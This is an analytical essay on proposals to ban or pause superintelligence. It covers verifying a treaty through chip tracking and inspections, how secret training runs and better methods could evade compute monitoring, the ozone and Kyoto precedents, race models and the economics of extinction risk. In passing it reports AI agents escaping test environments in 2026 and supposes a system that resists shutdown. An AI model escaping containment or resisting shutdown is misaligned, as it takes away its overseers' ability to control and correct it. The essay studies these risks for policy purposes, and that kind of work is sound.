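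These events show that a government can act within days when it knows which company to contact and the model runs on that company's computers. They are much weaker evidence that it could enforce a long ban, because Anthropic complied, the restriction lasted less than three weeks, and the models still existed when it ended. An order like this also couldn't recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone could already download. To stop a dangerous system from existing, the government would have to act before or during training, when there is no public product to withdraw.

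### What inspectors would check

Verifying a ban would mostly depend on tracking AI chips. The chips are expensive, very few companies can make them, and leading models need thousands of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Under the draft treaty, governments would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would also have to find the chips already in use by combining sales records, company reports, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

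Scher and colleagues argue that governments must monitor older chips too, even though new ones will soon outnumber them. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, since a million can do the same work whatever their share of the world's total. Voluntary declarations wouldn't be enough, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

The treaty would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them running continuously would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

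Inspectors at the monitored sites would have to determine whether the chips were running existing models, which would be allowed, or training new ones. At first, inspectors would need regular physical access. Tamper-resistant devices inside the chips could eventually do some of this checking remotely and make inspections less intrusive, but remote checking is still at an early stage.

How well inspection can work depends heavily on the size of the forbidden training run. On the same assumption about chip speed, a three-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires about 127,000 chips and as much power as a small city, which would be very hard to hide. A three-month run of 10²⁴ FLOP requires only about 127 chips. Inspectors could therefore be quite confident of detecting the largest projects, but much less confident of detecting those just above the treaty's limit.

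Better training methods would gradually make it impossible to enforce the treaty by monitoring compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than 10²² after a little over four years, below the treaty's monitoring threshold. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided roughly two years' worth of improvement by itself.

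The treaty therefore restricts research as well as training, although Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. But people can carry ideas in their heads, and interviews provide much weaker evidence than counting chips does.

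Suppose inspectors have a 30 percent chance each year of discovering a secret project. A project that needs ten years has about a 3 percent chance of finishing undetected. If better methods cut the time needed to two years, the chance rises to 49 percent. These invented numbers illustrate why a research ban could matter even if inspectors enforced it imperfectly, since slowing the discovery of better methods would give them more time to find a project.

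Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their system would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They also warned that it might fail as chips spread or if researchers found a kind of AI that needs far less compute, and said it was hard to predict how well enforcement would work. Their caution seems right, because no government has ever verified a limit on AI training, and a secret training run, unlike illegal CFC-11 production, doesn't release a gas that other countries can measure.

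### If one country goes first

A national ban could push AI development to other countries. This is an obvious problem for Britain, because most leading development happens in the United States and China. The clause that requires the government to seek a global ban may therefore be the most useful part of the British bill.

An American ban would stop much more. But Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Catching up wouldn't necessarily mean reaching superintelligence, since nobody knows how far away that is.

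Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has often criticised AI companies, objected in September 2026 that a unilateral permanent ban goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". According to Roll Call, Casar answered complaints about a pause without an international agreement by saying that no other industry may rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding law, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a law can be binding in the United States and have no force in China.

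A better defence is that the United States may need to stop before it can credibly ask others to do so, and the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. The United States would lose relatively little from a six-month pause if China joined in that time, but a permanent pause would do more harm than good if China never joined. Congress could reduce this risk by making the ban on superintelligence last only while negotiations continue, or by delaying its full effect until China adopts a matching law.

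Either version would need leaders who want an agreement. In September President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A leader who believes this has a strong reason not to stop first. Scher and colleagues don't think either government is worried enough to sign their treaty now, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows.

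The treaty would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stay out, somewhat like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules. Members could offer access to AI services as a reward for joining. If a country went ahead with a banned project anyway, members could impose sanctions and then turn to other means of disrupting it. Scher and colleagues don't specify these means, but compare them to past interventions against forbidden weapons programmes, which have included sabotage and air strikes. Enforcing the treaty could therefore start a conflict, especially if the evidence against a suspected project was uncertain.

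Secret AI development is a danger even among treaty members. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI facilities probably didn't exist in 2025, but that governments may build them once they take superintelligence more seriously. If one member suspected another of cheating, it might leave the treaty and race to build superintelligence. This is a reason to set up inspections early, while there are fewer secret facilities to find.

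### Lost benefits and powerful enforcers

A ban would also prevent some good things. If more capable AI would have raised world economic growth by one percentage point a year, a ten-year ban would leave the economy about a tenth smaller than without one. Some patients would die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. The loss would be largest if the fears about superintelligence turned out to be wrong.

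The draft treaty has a lower compute limit than the draft American bill, but it would let people keep using existing models. The bill could make some current models illegal to possess or deploy, because it bans systems with precursor characteristics. Keeping today's AI makes a halt much easier to accept, because businesses and hospitals could spend years finding new uses for it.

Critics of a halt might prefer to let AI advance while investing in defences, such as better vaccines and more secure software. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may move faster than defenders, and that some weapons may have no affordable defence. This is plausible for biological weapons but harder to assess for technologies that only a superintelligence could invent, and the case for a ban partly depends on those technologies.

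Enforcement would also give governments a lot of power. Under the treaty, two governments would dominate a council that sets limits for the world, while officials tracked chips and questioned scientists about their work. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this power, but they argue that the alternative is worse because, without a halt, one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They also note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publishing nuclear research.

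This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it. If superintelligence is decades away, surveillance would start immediately to prevent a dictatorship that is still hypothetical. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards, though an Executive Council that starts with two members is a weak form of shared control.

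A national department could abuse its powers more quietly. It could grant charters to companies that support the president and delay the others, or write rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. The June withdrawal shows how fast officials can remove a product, and they could do the same to a company they dislike. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder, although a court would need to keep an emergency order in force while it heard the case.

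## Does dangerous AI development meet the conditions under which bans or incentives worked?

The CFC phase-out worked in a market with a few large producers and workable substitutes, and scientists could measure the damage CFCs caused. Carbon prices have modestly reduced emissions that come from almost everyone. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, resembles CFCs in some ways and carbon dioxide in others. It differs most from both in how much a country or company might gain by breaking the rules.

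| Condition | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A few large chemical companies | Almost everyone | A handful at the frontier, more a few months behind |
| Available substitutes | Good for most uses, once companies developed them | Good for electricity, poor for some industries | Good for answering questions, poor for long autonomous work |
| Measurable activity | Yes, at the factory and in the air | Yes, mostly from fuel use | Large training runs yes, better methods no |
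| Shape of the harm | Builds up gradually | Builds up gradually, with possible tipping points | Unknown, possibly sudden |
| Reversibility | Recovery takes decades | Warming lasts for centuries | Possibly none after a loss of control |
| Agreement about the harm | Wide by 1988 | Wide on the science, less so on the cost | Very little on how likely it is |
| Gain from defecting | Small | Moderate | Possibly enormous, but disputed |

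### The evidence for the AI column

Few companies can build frontier AI. A regulator watching the six that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) would see most of the leading American work. But other developers are close behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. A performance gap is hard to convert into time, but Amodei more recently estimated that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

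Anyone can download an open-weight model, so far more people can use one than can build one. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had to withdraw its models from everybody to comply with the export controls of June 2026, because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that any business can run on its own computers. So a ban on the most advanced AI might have to restrain a handful of companies this year but many more the year after.

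Safer systems, such as the predictor LawZero described in July 2026, could replace agents for diagnosis or forecasting, but replacing them for weeks of autonomous work would be much harder. Inspectors can find a large data centre but can't easily detect a better training method. Ivanov's study of open models suggests that a perplexity limit would miss about half of recent progress.

The table's entry for the shape of the harm is a judgement, because nobody has observed it. AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026 without causing a disaster, which suggests that people may get some warning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. If that is roughly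 right, a policy that takes effect only after clear evidence of harm will have very little time to work.

Some mistakes would be hard to undo. Z.ai can't recall GLM-5.2 from everyone who has downloaded it, and a system that resisted shutdown would be even harder to remove.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Yann LeCun puts it at zero, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50 percent, and the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100 percent. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies, put it at about 10 to 25 percent. There is more agreement about testing. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks before release, and that European law sets requirements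 for the most capable models. About eight in ten Americans want more regulation of AI, according to polling reported in ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). But it is much easier to agree on testing models than on banning their development.

### Is AI more like ozone or the climate?

People who see the ozone treaty as a model for AI can point out that governments signed it before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole, and that DuPont resumed its search for substitutes only when limits seemed likely. So neither the disagreement about AI risk nor the lack of good substitutes rules out a treaty. The treaty's members also started with a 50 percent cut and tightened it within three years, which suggests an AI agreement could begin with modest limits. AI also has a bottleneck, since one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced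 chips.

Sceptics reply that ozone was an unusually easy problem. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and DuPont could also sell the substitutes, whereas frontier AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States expected the benefits of phasing out CFCs to far exceed the costs, even if no other country did the same. And no government thought that a better refrigerant would let it dominate its rivals.

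*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares proposals for international control of AI with those for atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union wouldn't accept the terms and both countries built large arsenals. The article suggests that steering AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities, and that joint research on safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail.

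The sceptics have the better argument about incentives. Even a government very worried about AI would gain less by stopping alone than the United States expected to gain from stopping CFCs, because a rival might build the same system several months later. The ozone precedent is more useful as a guide to designing limits, particularly on starting early and making the limits easy to tighten.

The economist James Broughel has used another environmental treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, to argue against global AI rules. The 1997 treaty required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about five percent on average, but set no limits for China or India. The United States never ratified it. Canada, which was far off its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Global carbon dioxide emissions grew by about half between 1990 and 2012.

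Kyoto is a good argument against a treaty that leaves out major countries and barely penalizes those that break their promises. It's a weaker argument against global rules in general, because the ozone treaty was also global and had much better incentives. An AI treaty would also need fewer members to be useful. If the United States and China both kept to it, it would cover nearly all frontier development, but it would probably fail if either stayed out.

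### What a country gains by staying out of a treaty

Suppose ten equal countries share a pollution problem. A country that cuts its pollution pays $4 billion, and each of the ten, including that country, gains $1 billion. If all ten cut, each has a net gain of $6 billion. But a country that does nothing while the other nine cut gains $9 billion. Each country would rather leave the work to the others, and if they all reason this way, nobody cuts.

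Trade restrictions can change this. Suppose each member stops buying certain goods from non-members, which costs each outsider $500 million per member. Joining still costs a country $3 billion more than it gains from its own cut. But if the other nine have joined, staying out costs it $4.5 billion in lost trade, so it joins too.

The restrictions work only when enough countries take part. In this example, an outsider facing three members loses just $1.5 billion in trade, so it stays out, and the members would be better off leaving. A country gains by joining once more than six others have joined. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, with at least two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to make cuts before it knew that many others would.

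An AI treaty could use access to chips to persuade countries to join, as Scher and colleagues propose, much as the ozone treaty used trade rules. Withholding chips would work better in one way, because a country that can't buy them will struggle to build the forbidden system, whereas a country that couldn't sell refrigerators could still make CFCs. Most countries would probably join, since they have no leading AI company to give up and their hospitals and businesses would want the hardware.

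China is the hard case. The United States already restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so threatening to withhold them adds little. Offering to lift the restrictions would be worth much more, but the same chips could go into a secret project, so the members would have to insist that they stay in monitored data centres. The offer will also lose value as China makes more of its own chips. Access to American models would be worth even less, because Chinese companies can build a close substitute.

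### How strong is the incentive to race?

If chips can't settle the matter, much depends on what the leading countries and companies think they would lose by slowing down. Guerreiro and colleagues cite unpublished work by Lian and Schaab, *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition* (2026), on how competition between countries shapes their incentives to regulate. Other recent models differ on how strong that competition is.

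In Gan's model, three companies divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. Each wants to finish first, and a catastrophe at one company ruins all of them. If they race, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about four percent.

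Companies hurry mostly because of competition. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when it is small. Waiting a month reduces the value of what a company hopes to win by 0.25 percent. The company counts only a third of the danger it creates, so if impatience were its only reason to hurry, it would accept a month's delay that reduced the hazard by at least 0.0075. When it might also lose first place, the delay must reduce the hazard by about 0.083, roughly 11 times as much.

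These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 75 percent risk at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, competition accounts for 44 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65 percent.

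The model is more useful for comparing policies. When one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry becomes much less safe than if the same rule applied to every company. The White House Accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In the model, even requiring every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety would reduce the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because each company would still gain by going faster.

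Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when there are more than a certain number of firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. This is an unusual case in which a less competitive market might be safer.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about countries, and argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition in October 2025.) In their model, two countries each choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The choice depends largely on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be.

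Here is a simpler version with invented odds. Two equally capable countries each have a 50 percent chance of winning if they make the same choice, and second place is worth nothing. If only one races, it has a 90 percent chance of winning, provided there is no catastrophe. Each country that races adds an independent 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Racing is better whatever the other country does if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.8 times as bad as winning would be good, and pausing is always better if it would be more than about 2.2 times as bad. Between those numbers, each country does best by matching the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

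At a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, both countries should pause, because most people would consider human extinction far more than twice as bad as winning would be good. But governments act on their own estimates of the risk. If they put it at one percent, racing is the better choice unless a catastrophe would be more than about 39 times as bad as winning would be good. Two governments could therefore agree on how bad extinction would be and disagree about whether to race.

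The thresholds also depend on how much second place is worth. If it were worth 30 percent as much as first, they would fall from 1.8 and 2.2 to about 0.9 and 1.2. Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, reports the economist Jason Furman's view that being first will probably matter only in some areas, while the risk of AI going rogue is shared. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further, arguing that the contest with China isn't really a race and isn't worth running. If governments came to believe this, a treaty would be much easier to reach.

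*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from Roussel and colleagues. It finds that a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't deter the race, and makes rational developers release a dangerous system in more situations where they expect doing so to leave them worse off. The two-country example shows how this can happen if the first racer already creates all the danger and a second adds none. A country whose rival is racing then gains no safety by pausing, so it races too, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether one country's restraint reduces the danger. The 2025 paper suggests that developers promise in advance to share the winner's profits, so that losing the race is less bad for them.

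Abiri argues that countries that drop safety rules to get ahead in the AI race all become less secure. The case for deregulating assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation, and that a country is safer for being ahead. Abiri has good evidence against the first assumption, since rivals have caught up within months. In *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the economist Kenneth Rogoff similarly argues that a permanent race is self-defeating if China can copy each American breakthrough. But even a short lead could be decisive if it came just as AI began to automate its own improvement.

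Abiri's claim that good rules can help innovation is less relevant to a ban, because the supporting research is mostly about environmental rules that pushed companies to make the same products more cleanly. A limit meant to slow AI development will slow it if it works. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites China as evidence that a country can regulate AI and still compete, but China's most important rules mainly govern what chatbots may tell the public, so its example doesn't show that a country can cap its models' abilities and keep up.

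A country can still usefully regulate some AI risks alone. Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, observes that nobody would wait for China before letting Americans sue a power plant over its smoke. The same goes for fraud or cyberattacks that harm people at home, and Sunstein thinks an American regulator for such risks would be a good idea. A reader replied that the present debate is mostly about existential risk, where there may be one winner and a small chance that everyone loses. The objection is fair, because cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide does some good whatever China does, while stopping one superintelligence project may do little if another continues.

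### How much extinction risk could the benefits justify?

Whether a country should want a treaty at all depends on how the danger compares with the benefits. Growiec and Prettner ask how large a chance of immediate extinction would be worth accepting in return for AI that made the economy grow by 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent. The answer is:

Highest acceptable risk = 1 − W₀ / W₁

- W₀ is the total value of the future without such AI.
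- W₁ is the total value of the future with it, if nothing goes wrong.

The calculation discounts future welfare by three percent a year and counts extinction as zero. If W₁ were twice W₀, the highest acceptable risk would be 50 percent. The result therefore depends on how much better people's lives become as they get richer, which economists describe with a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, without limit, but when it is 2, welfare approaches a ceiling.

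Growiec and Prettner consider a risk aversion of 2 realistic. At that level, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is about one in 100,000, so nearly every published estimate of the risk would justify a ban. If risk aversion is 1, the highest acceptable risk rises to 45 percent, and even a 25 percent chance of extinction would be worth taking.

The one-in-100,000 figure also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the level at which life is worth no more than death. Their results match a starting value of about 47,000, as if a person who spends $47,000 a year would find life worthless only at $1 a year. With risk aversion at 2, that person already has all but one part in 47,000 of the greatest welfare possible, so no amount of growth could justify more than a tiny risk. Putting other starting values into the same model gives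 these results:

| Consumption today, as a multiple of the level at which life is worth nothing | Acceptable risk, risk aversion of 1 | Acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | 45% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 64% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 77% | 5.5% |

The acceptable risk in the last column rises almost 5,000-fold, so one in 100,000 is not a reliable safety standard. The model's broader conclusion is more robust. If the risk is 10 to 25 percent, as the heads of the AI companies have suggested, then in every row never building the technology is better when risk aversion is 2, and building it is better when risk aversion is 1. At those levels of risk, the answer depends more on what extra wealth is worth than on whose risk estimate is right. If the risk is one percent, the starting value matters as well.

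Other assumptions move the answer less. If AI raised growth only to five percent, the acceptable risk with risk aversion at 1 would fall from 45 percent to about 9 percent. With 30 percent growth and a discount rate of 0.2 percent instead of three, the acceptable risk would rise to 88 percent, because patient people give more weight to the great wealth of the distant future. Growiec and Prettner also mention evolutionary reasons why people might be more cautious about a risk that hits everyone at once than about a similar risk to each person separately, which would favour the stricter column. If AI cured diseases, the acceptable risk would be higher.

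A risk that people would accept rather than give up the technology may still be worth reducing. Even with risk aversion at 1, people in the model would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With the starting value of 100, they would still give up 77 percent. Spending on that scale isn't realistic, but these figures suggest that a large tax to pay for safety research, or a strict approval system, could be worthwhile even for someone who wants the technology built.

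It could also justify a delay. Growiec and Prettner compare building the technology now with never building it, but governments can also wait. Using their numbers, with risk aversion at 1, waiting five years is better than building at once if it cuts the risk from 10 percent to less than about 4 percent. Waiting ten years isn't worth it even if it eliminates the risk, because people would lose too many years of very fast growth. With risk aversion at 2, those years of growth are worth almost nothing, so even a small reduction in the risk would justify either delay.
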